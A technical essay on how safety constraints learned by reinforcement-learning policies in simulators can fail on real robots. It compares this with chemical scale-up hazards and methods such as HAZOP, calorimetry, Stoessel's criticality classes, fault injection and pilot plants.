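Domain randomization changes the numbers in a simulator's equations but not the equations themselves. As and colleagues trained race-car policies in a simplified simulator without tyre forces, then tested them in a more realistic one that included those forces. Widening the randomized range of the throttle parameter from 0.4–0.6 to 0.1–0.9 still did not keep the car within its budget, because no throttle setting in the simple model makes a tyre slide.

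To speed up training, engineers sometimes use a reduced-order model, which keeps only some of a system's variables. Rabiei and colleagues used one to train a policy for a quadrotor, a drone with four rotors that has to tilt before it can move sideways. Their model omitted the tilting motion, so the simulated drone instantly took on any tilt the policy commanded. The policy had to reach a target on the edge of the safe region without leaving that region.

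They then ran the policy on a fuller simulation, in which a second controller turned the drone towards the commanded tilt. Turning takes time, so the drone can still be accelerating towards the boundary after the policy commands it to brake. The researchers varied the speed and damping of this second controller and ran each version from 100 starting states. The drone left the safe region only when the controller was both slow (a natural frequency of 5 radians per second or less) and poorly damped (a damping ratio of 0.6 or less), so that it tended to swing past the commanded tilt. For each of the other versions, zero violations in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3 percent.

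Rabiei and colleagues also prove that the probability of staying safe throughout a run is at least

$$1-\delta-\frac{K}{1-\alpha}\,(e_0+\beta V).$$

Here $\delta$ is the failure probability allowed in training, $e_0$ is the initial error in tilt and $\alpha$ is the fraction of that error left after each step. $V$ is the total change in the commanded tilt over the run, $\beta$ is the error that each unit of change adds, and $K$ measures how strongly tilt affects the drone's motion. The guarantee weakens five times as much with a slow controller at $\alpha=0.9$ as with one at $\alpha=0.5$. It also weakens more if the policy keeps changing its commands. Leaving out the tilting motion therefore does little harm if the real drone tilts quickly and the policy commands it smoothly.

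In *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*, Xu and Tran (2025) trained two controllers to balance a pendulum on a moving cart while keeping the cart within 0.2 metres of the centre of its track. They trained one on a detailed model and the other on a linear model without friction, and both worked in simulation. In the laboratory, the controller from the linear model failed in three of five runs and shook constantly in the other two. The controller from the detailed model kept the pendulum upright even after taps that tilted it by up to about 14 degrees. There had been a small warning in simulation, where the controller from the linear model balanced the pendulum on the detailed model but let the cart drift slightly past the 0.2-metre limit.

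Leaving out friction had looked reasonable because it had little influence on the pendulum without a controller. With the controller from the linear model, cart friction ranked fifth among the twelve parameters that influenced the motion, and with the other controller it ranked ninth. So whether an omission matters can depend on the policy, which does not yet exist when the engineer writes the simulator.

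### Optimization towards the edge and towards the errors

Training searches for the policy with the highest reward that satisfies the constraint. If a robot can get more reward by taking more risk, the best policy will take all the risk the constraint allows, and then even a tiny error in the simulator can cause the robot to break the constraint on hardware.

A small example from As and colleagues proves this. A robot chooses once between two actions, each of which can lead to either of two states. One state brings a reward of 1 and a cost of 1 at every later step, and the other brings neither. With $\gamma=0.9$, entering the costly state adds $0.9/(1-0.9)=9$ to the total cost. The table shows one set of numbers that fits the example, with a budget of 4.95.

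| | Probability of costly state, simulated | Expected cost, simulated | Probability of costly state, real | Expected cost, real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First action | 0.55 | 4.95 | 0.60 | 5.40 |
| Second action | 0.50 | 4.50 | 0.55 | 4.95 |

Training selects the first action because it earns more reward and exactly meets the budget in simulation. On hardware, that action exceeds the budget, while the second action would have met it. Even a tiny error causes this failure if the selected action uses the whole budget in simulation. Averaging across simulators isn't the cause, because all the simulators in the example are identical.

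The general bound is exact in this case. The two final states are one unit apart and have future costs of 10 and 0, so $L=10$ and $\gamma L/(1-\gamma)=90$. The discrepancy is 0.05 at the first step and zero afterwards, which gives a discounted mean of 0.005. The bound therefore adds $90\times 0.005=0.45$, the amount by which the real cost exceeds the simulated one. A margin based on the bound can be larger than necessary, but this example shows that an engineer cannot assume it is.

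A tight budget also leaves no margin for changes in the surroundings. *Positive Safety Margins from Artificial Potential Field Reward Augmentation* (2026) points out that a policy can satisfy a limit on expected collisions at the obstacle size used in training but have no guaranteed clearance around larger ones.

Optimization can also steer a policy towards the simulator's errors. Suppose two ways of walking both have a simulated cost of 9. On hardware, the first still has a cost of 9, but the second has a cost of 13 because the simulator underestimates how much the feet slip. The same error makes the robot seem faster in simulation, so training will choose the second. The more ways of walking it tries, the more likely it is that the one with the best score scored well partly because of an error. In the bound, this changes $\bar D(\pi)$, which depends on the states the policy visits. An engineer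 might measure a mean discrepancy of 0.1 with a cautious policy, and training might then find a faster policy with a discrepancy of 0.2. In the earlier example, the term added to the simulated cost would double from 1.8 to 3.6.

*Into My Arms* (2026) describes a robot that moves people from a bed to a wheelchair. The simulator held the wheelchair in place, and some policies learned to push hard against it to help position the person. A real wheelchair would have tipped over. The researchers made the simulated chair larger than the real one, so that the robot no longer touched the chair on hardware.

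The best policy in a simulator can be impossible to carry out on hardware. Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026), in *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, call a combination of state and action realizable if some policy could reach it on the real system. A policy is unrealizable if its simulated runs include any unrealizable combination.

They prove with a five-state example that such a policy can be the best one in simulation. In the example, the shortest route to the goal passes through a state from which the real system cannot recover. One such arrangement has a start, a goal, a shortcut and two states on a longer route. The robot earns a reward of 1 for the step that reaches the goal, and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.9$. In simulation, the shortcut takes two steps and has a discounted return of 0.9, while the longer route takes three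 steps and has a discounted return of 0.81. The best simulated policy therefore takes the shortcut, but on hardware the robot gets stuck there and earns nothing. Their proof concerns reward, but a safety constraint has the same weakness, because any cost the simulator records between the shortcut and the goal comes from a motion the real robot never makes.

The proof does not show how often this happens, but Yu and colleagues also saw policies exploit simulator errors in experiments with a robot hand. In a ball-pushing task, a policy trained without restrictions learned to strike the table hard and trap the ball, which worked only with the simulator's contact physics. Training worked much better when it was largely restricted to actions that a policy trained on real demonstrations could already produce. Across eight tasks, average success on hardware rose from 37.8 percent for the demonstration-trained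 policy to 89.9 percent after the restricted training. These policies had no cost budget, so the experiments are evidence that training exploits simulator errors, but they do not measure how often this breaks a safety constraint.

### Costs that hardware measures differently

A simulator can calculate the cost from the exact current state. On hardware, the cost usually comes from sensor readings, which are noisy and slightly out of date. The noise and delay can make the recorded cost wrong, and they can also raise the true cost because the policy acts on the same readings.

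Suppose a joint must stay below 1.00 radian and is moving toward that limit at 4 radians per second. A reading that is 50 milliseconds old shows 0.90 when the joint is already at 1.10. The policy keeps driving the joint in the same direction because the reading is below the limit, and the log records no violation. Noise can distort the log in either direction. If the joint stays at 0.98 and the sensor noise has a standard deviation of 0.02, about 16 percent of readings will show a violation that did not happen. If the joint stays at 1.02, about 16 percent of readings will miss a real one.

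Limits on force or torque have a further problem because these signals depend on the robot's low-level controller. The simulator in *Into My Arms* used an idealized controller that differed from the robot's. The simulated and real torques diverged more as the joints moved faster, so a torque limit would have given different costs in simulation and on the robot.

The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Control Systems with Time Delays* (2026) warns that delays can cause overshoot and constraint violations even in a system that normally performs acceptably. In *When Delay Meets Drift*, Liu and Thapa Magar (2026) ran 4,000 simulated episodes to measure how delay combines with another change. They used π0.5, a model that turns camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They counted a violation if the robot moved an uninvolved object more than 2 cm, or pressed on such an object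 or the table with more than 150 newtons of force.

| Share of episodes with a violation | No delay | Delay of 400 ms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera as in training | 4.5% | 8.0% |
| Camera turned by 60° | 21.5% | 58.5% |

Delay alone added 3.5 percentage points to the violation rate, and the turned camera alone added 17. Adding both increases to the baseline would give an expected rate of 25 percent of episodes, less than half the actual rate when the changes were combined. Liu and Thapa Magar suggest that each change uses up part of a safety margin and that harm occurs only once the margin is gone. The delay is plausible, since the model needs 221 ms for each calculation on one consumer graphics card. However, the researchers imposed the delay in simulation, and they tested only one model, which had no safety constraint of the kind discussed here.

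### Counterparts in chemical scale-up

Each of the five mechanisms has a rough counterpart in chemistry.

| Mechanism | Nearest counterpart in scale-up |
|---|---|
| Averaging over simulators | Designing for average cooling. A vessel with a Semenov number of 0.3 has a steady temperature, but if its wall transfers a quarter less heat than average, the number is 0.4 and the mixture runs away |
| Small errors that add up | A slow reaction that gradually warms a large vessel, although a small flask would lose the heat |
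| Missing effects | The reaction between sodium and the solvent at T2 |
| Optimization | Synthron's manager enlarging his batches until the condenser was close to its limit |
| Measurement | A thermometer that lags by one minute and so reads 5 °C too low while the mixture warms by 5 °C per minute |

The comparison works best for missing effects, which further tests of the same kind cannot reveal in either field. It is weakest for optimization, because a reaction does not change in response to testing. Sodium and diglyme react violently when hot enough, and T2's test batches were a fair sample of what happens in a one-litre vessel under the same conditions. A trained policy's simulated cost is less reliable, because training selected the policy for its results in the same simulators.

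Chemists also adjust their recipes based on test results, as T2's chemist did to improve his yield, but they usually change only a few quantities, such as temperature and feed rate, and can say what each one does. Nobody can say what each parameter of a neural network does. Retraining can also change which simulator errors matter, as the pendulum controllers showed.

Chemists also have better ways to extrapolate. Conservation of energy limits how much heat a known reaction can release, and therefore how hot the mixture can become. Knoechel and Wood used this limit to calculate how far their mixture might heat itself if cooling failed, and the Semenov number accounts for changes in vessel size. Nobody has established a comparable rule for how a learned policy's safety cost changes when, for example, the robot becomes 20 percent heavier.

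*Dimensionless Policies Based on the Buckingham π Theorem* (Girard, 2023) shows that a policy transfers exactly between two systems if all their relevant dimensionless ratios are equal. For example, a pendulum four times as long as another swings half as fast. The short pendulum's policy will work on the long one if the engineer rescales time and torque to match and the motor's maximum torque has grown in proportion to the torque from gravity. *Zero-Shot Policy Transfer in Reinforcement Learning using Buckingham's Pi Theorem* (2025) applies this rescaling to existing policies, including one for a physical pendulum, and finds that it helps even when the ratios are not quite equal.

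These results weaken but do not remove the contrast with chemistry. Girard leaves open whether the method is practical for complex systems with many variables. The method also requires the engineer to list every variable that matters, so a friction term the engineer left out of the simulator would be missing from the ratios too.

### Known physics and measurable gaps

A roboticist might reply that robots are more predictable than this suggests. Robots also obey known physics, and a motor can deliver only so much torque, whatever the policy commands. Engineers can measure much of the sim-to-real gap, then improve the simulator or leave a margin. Xu and Tran's detailed model included the friction that their simpler one lacked, and the controller it produced worked on the real pendulum.

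Other experiments support this reply. *Constrained Differentiable Policy Learning for Safe Quadrotor Navigation* (2026) reports a test of a drone policy in a second, more detailed simulator. The drone's deepest intrusion into the space reserved for obstacles averaged 0.1 mm in the first simulator and 18.8 mm in the second, with a worst case of 97.1 mm over 100 flights. Making the obstacles about 10 cm larger during training would have covered all of these intrusions. The researchers then repeated ten of the flights with a physical drone and saw no intrusions, but a sample that small is compatible with a true intrusion rate of up to 26 percent.

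*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) offers stronger evidence, from 500 trials with a wheeled robot. The robot's task success rate fell from 98.3 percent in simulation to 90.0 percent on hardware, but its safety rate hardly changed (99.1 and 99.2 percent). The policy deliberately kept some distance from its limits, and the laboratory had the same layout as the simulation. A constraint can therefore hold despite a sim-to-real gap, at least under these conditions.

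The reply is more convincing about the machine than about the policy. Engineers can use physics to predict how a joint will respond to a given torque, but not which torque a neural network will command in a state absent from its training. They can also measure the gap only in states the hardware has visited. Retraining the policy can change which states matter, so measurements made with the old policy may understate the gap for the new one.

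## Looking for hazards that the simulator leaves out

Engineers can measure only the effects they think of measuring, and T2's owners probably never thought of a reaction between sodium and their solvent. Chemical engineers look for such hazards before production starts, using team reviews and laboratory tests far outside the normal range. A team with a simulation-trained policy can do both, but it must run some of the tests on hardware to get the same benefit.

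### How a HAZOP works

A HAZOP (hazard and operability study) is based on the assumption that accidents begin with deviations from what the designers intended, as *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (2021) explains. The team lists these deviations and asks what each would lead to.

The company first assembles a team of people with different knowledge of the process. Pharmaceutical Processing World's *Safety Testing In Scale-Up* (2011) recommends staff from research, safety, engineering, the pilot plant and production, possibly with an operator and a mechanic. The team divides the plant into parts, such as the feed line and the cooling jacket, and lists the important variables in each, such as flow, temperature and time. It then combines every variable with guide words such as "no", "more", "less", "reverse" and "late", so "no"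 and "flow" become "no flow". For each combination that makes sense, the team records possible causes, the consequence and the existing safeguard, and asks for a better safeguard if that one is too weak.

The guide words make people discuss failures that none of them has seen. T2 apparently never held the HAZOP its consultant had advised. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board thinks a thorough one would probably have shown T2 that it needed to measure the reaction's heat and speed and the limits of the cooling system. The words "more temperature" would have led the team to ask what the mixture does above 193 °C, even if nobody knew about the second reaction. The chemist's records did not contain the answer.

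A review can still miss a hazard. Morton assessed its dye process in 1990 and 1995, but according to the Board, neither analysis considered a runaway reaction. The reviewers did not ask what would happen with too much heating or too little cooling, although Morton's researchers had already found that the dye could decompose.

### Six rows for a learned cooling controller

Suppose a company has trained a policy in simulation to cool a batch reactor. The policy reads the temperature every few seconds and sets the coolant valve, and its safety constraint is a maximum temperature. The simulator solves the heat balance for one reaction and assumes that the mixture is uniform, the valve always reaches the commanded position, and the thermometer has no delay. Six rows of the HAZOP might look like this.

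| Deviation | Possible cause | Consequence | Safeguard | Can the simulator represent it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less cooling flow | Blocked pipe, valve stuck half shut | Mixture heats up and may run away | Flow meter with an alarm | Yes, with a lower flow |
| More reactant | Operator loads an extra drum | Jacket cannot remove all the heat | Weighing the charge | Yes, with a higher starting concentration |
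| Reverse heat flow | Hot oil leaks into the jacket during cooling | Jacket warms the mixture | Thermometer in the jacket | Yes, with a higher coolant temperature |
| Late temperature reading | Thick sheath around the thermometer | Policy starts cooling too late | Second, faster thermometer | Only after someone adds a delay |
| No stirring | Motor failure, broken shaft | Hot spots, then a burst of heat if stirring resumes | Feed stops when the motor stops | No, because it assumes a uniform mixture |
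| Another reaction as well as the intended one | Temperature above the tested range | Runaway with little warning | Laboratory tests at higher temperatures | No, until a chemist has measured it |

Domain randomization can cover the first three rows because they only change numbers in the simulator's equations. The delay needs new code, which an engineer could write in an afternoon. Stirring needs a much more complicated model of the liquid. The engineer can't model the reaction in the last row until a chemist finds it.

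A "yes" in the table means that the simulator could produce the deviation, but training may not have included it. For example, if the randomized coolant flow never fell below 80 percent of normal, the policy was never trained on a half-shut valve.

The consequence column is harder to fill in for a learned controller than for an ordinary one. Many ordinary controllers open the valve further as the temperature rises above its target, so the team can work out that the valve will end up fully open if the flow is too low. The team can't work this out by inspecting a neural network, so it has to run the policy. The policy may never have encountered a fully open valve and a rising temperature together in training, and it might start to close the valve. Pharmaceutical Processing World similarly recommends following up each deviation in a chemical process with a calculation or, more usually, an experiment.

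A HAZOP team normally examines one deviation at a time, because the number of combinations soon becomes unmanageable. A worksheet with 60 deviations has 1,770 pairs. But accidents often involve more than one deviation, and a single fault can cause several. T2 operated its water valves with compressed air, so a loss of air pressure could have disabled more than one valve at once.

### HAZOP and STPA on machine-learning components

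A related method, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), starts from commands instead of process variables. The team draws the control loop and asks, for each command, whether it could be dangerous to withhold it, to give it, to give it too early or too late, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long.

For the cooling policy, asking when it would be dangerous to cool brings up a hazard that is missing from the six rows above. If the policy overcools the mixture while an operator is still feeding in an ingredient, the reaction slows down and the unreacted ingredient accumulates. It can then react all at once when the mixture warms up. (A HAZOP row for "less temperature" should reveal the same thing.)

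Researchers have tried both methods on systems with learned parts. *A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Conmy and colleagues, 2022) examines an underwater vehicle that uses a camera and a neural network to find its dock. The usual guide words worked well for the vehicle as a whole. For example, applying "no" to the camera data showed that losing the data could lead to an erratic path and that an acoustic guidance system could serve as a backup. The researchers added guide words such as "wrong", "incomplete" and "perturbed" (tampered with by an attacker) to cover how developers collect data and train the network. These produced sensible rows about mislabelled images and poisoned data.

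Their rows for the inside of the network are much less useful. One lists "wrong outputs" as the hazard, too few layers as the cause and deeper layers as the remedy. That does not help an engineer work out which images would send the vehicle off course. The researchers also concede that choosing guide words is quite subjective, so another team might have produced a different list.

In *STPA for Learning-Enabled Systems*, Qi, Dong and colleagues (2023) reviewed 31 papers, only two of which analysed how developers had built the system as well as how it operated. That omission is serious for a learned policy, because a failure may originate in training. When the researchers analysed an emergency-braking controller, they added entries for mistakes such as an incomplete reward function. They rated their version as more comprehensive than ordinary STPA but slower and more expensive, and they did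 not check whether the extra entries predicted real failures.

Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues (2026) went further in *RL-STPA* and tested the policy itself. Their simulated delivery drone had to stay at least 0.25 metres from obstacles. Since they could not read the policy's logic from its network, they split the flight into phases and tested each one separately. The table gives the results for flying past a single tree.

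| Wind speed | Successful flights |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| 2.25 m/s | 100% |
| 4.5 m/s | 95% |
| 9 m/s | 55% |
| 18 m/s | 40% |

The flight paths also showed that the drone sometimes came closer to the tree than the limit allowed, even without wind, when the success rate was 100%. Yet Senczyszyn and colleagues conclude that the drone is safe to deploy in conditions close to those of its training, with wind of up to 4.5 m/s. These violations make that conclusion hard to accept. The researchers do warn that real flights may fail in ways that no simulation can capture.

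These attempts show that teams can apply both methods to learned controllers and get useful tests from them. None of the three compared its list of hazards with the failures of a deployed system, so the number of hazards the methods miss is unknown.

### How hot the mixture can get, and how fast

Reaction calorimetry measures the heat of the intended reaction. A chemist runs the reaction in a small stirred vessel at its normal temperature and records the heat as it is released, which shows how much cooling the production reactor will need. To study a runaway reaction, chemists use an adiabatic test, in which almost no heat escapes, so the sample heats itself much as it would in the middle of a large tank.

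Knoechel and Wood used both on their epichlorohydrin mixture. In one calorimeter run, 379.86 grams of mixture gave off 86,970 joules, and each gram needed 3.758 joules to warm by 1 °C. If none of the heat escaped, the temperature would rise by

$$\Delta T_{\text{ad}}=\frac{86{,}970}{379.86\times 3.758}=60.9\ ^\circ\text{C}.$$

From the process temperature of 80 °C, the mixture would therefore reach about 141 °C. This is the MTSR (maximum temperature of the synthesis reaction), the highest temperature the intended reaction can produce by itself if cooling fails. In an adiabatic test, the mixture warmed by 59 °C after a correction for the heat that went into the test cell, which agreed well with the calculation.

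With a slow feed, only the unreacted fraction $X$ can still give off heat when cooling fails, so

$$\text{MTSR}=T_p+X\,\Delta T_{\text{ad}},$$

where $T_p$ is the process temperature. At the end of a two-hour feed $X$ was 9.5 percent, which gives an MTSR of 86 °C.

The formula can also be used to calculate the danger of overcooling. With a feed lasting 35 minutes, 24 percent of the epichlorohydrin was unreacted at 80 °C and 59 percent at 60 °C. The MTSR was 95 °C in the warmer mixture and 98 °C in the cooler one. So a policy that kept the mixture 20 °C further below its temperature limit would have made a cooling failure slightly worse, yet it would count as safer under a constraint on the current temperature. An engineer could avoid this mistake by constraining the MTSR instead, provided the simulator tracks how much epichlorohydrin has reacted.

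The operators also need to know how much time they have between the loss of cooling and the peak of the runaway, which is called the time to maximum rate. Chemists often look for the temperature at which this time is 24 hours, written $T_{D24}$. For the unwanted decomposition in this mixture, Knoechel and Wood put $T_{D24}$ at 115 °C. The time shrinks to 8 hours at 128.5 °C and to 4 hours at 137.6 °C.

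### Stoessel's five criticality classes

In 1993 the safety engineer Francis Stoessel proposed sorting processes by the order of four temperatures: the process temperature, the MTSR, $T_{D24}$ and the maximum technical temperature (MTT). In an open vessel, the MTT is the boiling point, because boiling carries heat away and can hold the temperature there. In a closed vessel, it is the temperature at which the pressure reaches its permitted limit.

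| Class | Temperatures from lowest to highest | What happens if cooling fails |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Process, MTSR, MTT, $T_{D24}$ | Mixture stays below its technical limit and does not decompose |
| 2 | Process, MTSR, $T_{D24}$, MTT | The same, but boiling would not prevent decomposition if something else heated the mixture |
| 3 | Process, MTT, MTSR, $T_{D24}$ | Mixture boils or reaches its pressure limit |
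| 4 | Process, MTT, $T_{D24}$, MTSR | The same, and it can go on to decompose |
| 5 | Process, $T_{D24}$, then MTSR and MTT in either order | Mixture can decompose before it reaches its technical limit |

The epichlorohydrin mixture is mostly water and boils at about 100 °C in an open vessel. If the operators add everything at once, the four temperatures from lowest to highest are 80 °C (process), 100 °C (MTT), 115 °C ($T_{D24}$) and 141 °C (MTSR), so the process is in class 4. With the two-hour feed, the MTSR drops to 86 °C, below both the MTT and $T_{D24}$, and the process moves to class 1.

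Knoechel and Wood note that class 1 applies only if the feed stops when cooling fails. The class also depends on the equipment. In a closed vessel with a technical limit of 142.6 °C, the same two recipes are in classes 5 and 2.

A class is only as good as the measurements behind it, and 115 °C is too low for most instruments to check directly. The times to maximum rate suggest that the decomposition speeds up threefold over 13.5 °C, or by a factor of $e$ over about 12.3 °C. If no heat escapes, the time to maximum rate is roughly this figure divided by the initial rate of heating. At 115 °C, the mixture must therefore start to warm at only

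$$\frac{12.3}{24\times 60}\approx 0.009\ ^\circ\text{C per minute}.$$

Knoechel and Wood used two adiabatic instruments, one that can detect heating as slow as 0.02 °C per minute and another that can detect 0.2 °C per minute. Neither would register anything at 115 °C, and they warn that a chemist might wrongly conclude that the mixture was stable there. Their own figure came from a model that combined tests at higher temperatures with a reading at 90 °C from a far more sensitive instrument, which can be very slow.

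### The Board's tests of the T2 recipe

After the explosion, the U.S. Chemical Safety Board commissioned 12 laboratory tests of T2's recipe. The first six, run in small open cells inside a protective vessel, revealed two bursts of heat, the second larger than the first. But some of the MCPD and solvent evaporated through the opening, so these tests could not show how violent the runaway might become.

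The other six tests used a larger, 116-millilitre cell. Its stirring broke the molten sodium into smaller droplets, as the mixer in T2's reactor did. The laboratory left the cell open in two of these tests and sealed it in the other four.

| Contents | Cell | Peak temperature | Peak pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T2 recipe | Open | 370 °C | 97 psi | Similar to the earlier tests |
| T2 recipe | Open | 355 °C | 78 psi | Similar to the earlier tests |
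| T2 recipe | Sealed | 475 °C | 1,512 psi | Cell burst |
| Sodium and solvent only | Sealed | No reading | No reading | Cell leaked |
| Sodium and solvent only | Sealed | 694 °C | 1,598 psi | Cell burst |
| T2 recipe | Sealed | 661 °C | 1,788 psi | Cell burst |

In the last test, the second reaction raised the pressure by up to 32,000 psi per minute, or more than 500 psi per second, and the temperature by up to 1,300 °C per minute, which is too fast for an operator to do anything about.

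In the fifth test, the cell burst even though it contained no MCPD, which linked the second reaction to the sodium and the solvent. T2's process would fall in class 4 or 5 of Stoessel's scheme, because the intended reaction could heat an uncooled mixture enough to start the second one.

Sealing the cell raised the peak pressure at least fifteenfold for the same recipe. A laboratory that used only open cells would have seen both reactions but badly underestimated the explosion.

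### Making a policy fail on purpose

An engineer can put a policy under similar stress by breaking parts of the system on purpose, which is known as fault injection. *Privileged Critic Training Enables Sensor-Free Thruster Fault Adaptation in End-to-End RL* (2026) describes a simple way to do this for a floating robot with eight thrusters. If the policy commands an opening $u$ between 0 and 1, the thruster delivers

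$$u_{\text{applied}}=s\,u+\delta .$$

A healthy thruster has $s=1$ and $\delta=0$. Lowering $s$ imitates a partial blockage, $s=0$ represents a dead thruster, and a positive $\delta$ represents a valve jammed open. The same formula applies to the coolant valve. If the policy commands 0.8 and $s$ is 0.5, the valve delivers 0.4. If $\delta$ is 0.3, coolant keeps flowing at 0.3 even when the policy commands zero, and the mixture may become too cold.

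*Failing Gracefully* (2026) covers a wider range of faults for robots, including motors that shut down, loose joints, noisy or drifting sensors and broken grippers. Its software changes the simulator's physics while the robot is moving, which is more realistic than adding noise to the commands. Some faults come on suddenly and others gradually. Gradual faults need particular attention when a policy has a safety constraint. A thermometer whose reading falls by 0.1 °C per hour is almost 17 °C too low after a week, which makes the recorded cost wrong too. In a simulator, the engineer can compare the policy's record with the true temperature.

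A simulated robot can survive a fault in a way that may not work on a physical one. In *Multi-Task Learning of Active Fault-Tolerant Controller for Leg Failures in Quadruped robots* (2024), the ordinary walking policy sometimes coped with a locked leg in simulation by letting the leg touch the ground often and slide quickly along it. The researchers judged this gait impractical for a real robot.

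Engineers can also stress a policy by starting it outside its training range. They might begin a run with the robot already tilted, or with the mixture 20 °C hotter than in any training run, and see whether the policy recovers. This tests the policy but adds no physics to the simulator. A simulation of only T2's intended reaction, started at 210 °C, would have shown that reaction going very fast, but it would not have shown the sodium reacting with the solvent.

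### Automated search for failures

Hand-picked faults and starting states cover only a small part of what can go wrong. A computer can search for failures instead, using earlier results to choose later tests.

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Robustness Assessment*, compared such a search with ordinary testing on a simulated four-legged robot. In four standard tests, with pushes of up to 100 newtons along each horizontal axis, the robot did not fall once in 1,000 trials. They then trained an adversary, a second policy rewarded for making the robot fall. It succeeded every time, with pushes no stronger than before. The 1,000 trials were good evidence that random pushes rarely topple this robot, but they gave no information about the worst possible sequence of pushes.

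The researchers also invited 100 volunteers with a background in robotics to make the robot fall, using joysticks to push it and change its commands. Each had five minutes, and three succeeded. Their robots stayed up for between 4 and 11.5 seconds on average, while a version of the adversary with similar restrictions needed 1.4 seconds. A HAZOP team would have days rather than five minutes, but the result still suggests that experience doesn't help people much in predicting how a neural network will fail.

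A policy that had performed well in an underground robotics competition was harder to defeat. The adversary could give it misleading commands, shift its orientation readings by up to 3° or apply small forces to the robot's feet. None of these alone made the simulated robot fall, but any two together did. This policy could easily have passed a review that considers deviations one at a time.

Shi and colleagues repeated part of the attack on the real robot, leaving out the forces because they could not reproduce them accurately. As in simulation, the robot stayed up with orientation errors of up to 2° and toppled with errors of up to 3°, though the team stopped the test before it hit the ground. Errors of this size are realistic, since the robot's own orientation estimate was sometimes off by almost 3° on a flat indoor floor. In simulation, a policy trained with random pushes, a form of domain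 randomization, withstood stronger attacks than one trained without them, but it still fell.

Hardware tests have confirmed other simulated failures. *RADIUM* (2024) describes a search that found a situation in which a camera-guided robot would crash, and the physical robot did crash. After the researchers repaired the policy, it avoided a crash in the worst new case the search could find.

A simulated failure is therefore worth taking seriously, but a simulated success is harder to interpret. *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (Sohail, Illaramendi and Arrieta, 2026) examines both on a small rover that steers by camera. The search placed patches of noise on the camera image, concentrating on the areas that most influenced the steering. Typically, 70 percent of the resulting patterns made the simulated rover leave its track, compared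 with 54 percent for an unguided search. The researchers then chose 60 patterns, half of which had caused a failure in simulation, and tried each once on the physical rover. Each pattern had run twice in simulation, so this gave 120 comparisons.

| | Physical rover left the track | Physical rover stayed on |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated rover left the track | 58 | 3 |
| Simulated rover stayed on | 28 | 31 |

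The physical rover failed in 95 percent of the cases where the simulated one failed, but it also left the track in 47 percent of the cases where the simulated one stayed on. A simulated success was therefore weak evidence of a physical one, at least for patterns that the search had designed to cause trouble. The physical track had tighter turns than the simulated one, which may explain some of the missed failures. The study also covers only one rover and one network, and the network had no cost budget.

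Running the policy in a second simulator takes little extra work and can reveal some of the hazards that the first leaves out, unless both leave out the same effect. The *ROBOGATE* (2026) project ran more than 40,000 simulated experiments on robot arms and other machines. One version of GR00T N1.6, a general-purpose robot model, was nearly perfect in one simulator and failed completely in another.

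A search can also include the target system. *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems* (2026) tests the target alongside a stand-in that is easier to run, and uses the results to choose what to test next. In a robot manipulation task with a budget of 70 samples, this method found at least one failure that occurred only in the target.

### The limits of imagination and apparatus

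A HAZOP can reveal only the hazards its team can imagine, and routine makes this worse. Pharmaceutical Processing World warns that a fixed procedure encourages a "check-list mentality", in which people stop thinking about what is peculiar to their own process. A team reviewing a learned controller might fill in every row for the valves and sensors and never ask how the policy earned its reward. Automated search helps because it needs no theory of why the policy would fail. However, someone must still decide what the search may change. Shi and colleagues would have found nothing if they had allowed their adversary only one kind of attack on the stronger policy.

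Tests have a different weakness. They reveal only what the apparatus can reproduce. The open cells in the T2 tests are one example. *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching* (2026) gives another. A humanoid robot called Digit fell over whenever it tried to walk backwards. The researchers adjusted their simulator to match data from the real robot, but no setting they found made the simulated robot fall in the same way. The data contained no successful backward steps to match. Policies retrained in the adjusted simulator failed on hardware in the same way as the original policy.

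Because chemists test the real chemicals, a sealed cell heated above 199 °C would have burst even if nobody in the laboratory had suspected the solvent. Fault injection in a simulator cannot reveal a hazard that the simulator leaves out. For HAZOP rows that the simulator cannot represent, such as loss of stirring, the team has to test the real equipment and arrange the test so that a failure does no harm.

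Even on hardware, a policy is harder to test by sampling than a chemical mixture. A well-chosen 116-millilitre sample of T2's recipe undergoes the same reactions as the full reactor, and a chemist can heat it through the full temperature range in a few hours. A walking robot has dozens of joint angles, speeds and sensor readings, and its behaviour in one combination of them may reveal very little about its behaviour in another.

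## Testing in stages between simulator and full deployment

A team eventually has to run the policy on the real machine, and even a careful team may have missed some hazards. It can limit the damage by moving towards full use in steps, as chemical companies do with pilot plants. T2 went from one litre to 9,300 litres in a single step, so its first ten production batches, three of which overheated, served as pilot tests in a full-size reactor.

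### What a pilot plant is for

A pilot plant should be large enough to behave like the production plant in the ways that matter, and small enough that a failure does limited harm. It usually has the same kind of jacket, pumps and valves as the production plant, and runs on the same grade of raw material. Engineers use it to check predictions from laboratory tests, such as how much cooling the reaction will need.

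Testing at an intermediate size makes such predictions more reliable because it shortens the extrapolation. Suppose a reaction's rate doubles with every 10 K rise in temperature, and its Semenov number $\psi$ is 0.02 in a one-litre vessel. The table splits a scale-up like T2's into three equal steps, each multiplying the volume by 21. Each step makes the vessel 2.76 times as wide and tall, so $\psi$ rises by the same factor.

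| Vessel | $\psi$ | Steady temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 1 litre | 0.02 | 0.3 K above coolant |
| 21 litres | 0.055 | 0.8 K above coolant |
| 440 litres | 0.15 | 2.6 K above coolant |
| 9,300 litres | 0.42 | None, the mixture runs away |

An engineer should work out $\psi$ from the measured temperature and scale that up, rather than extrapolate the temperature itself. The temperatures roughly triple at each step, which would suggest about 8 K in the production vessel. If the thermometer in the one-litre vessel could be wrong by 0.1 K, the predicted $\psi$ for production lies anywhere between 0.28 and 0.56, so the engineer cannot tell whether it will exceed the limit of 0.37. The same error in the 440-litre vessel gives a range of 0.41 to 0.43, which is above the limit.

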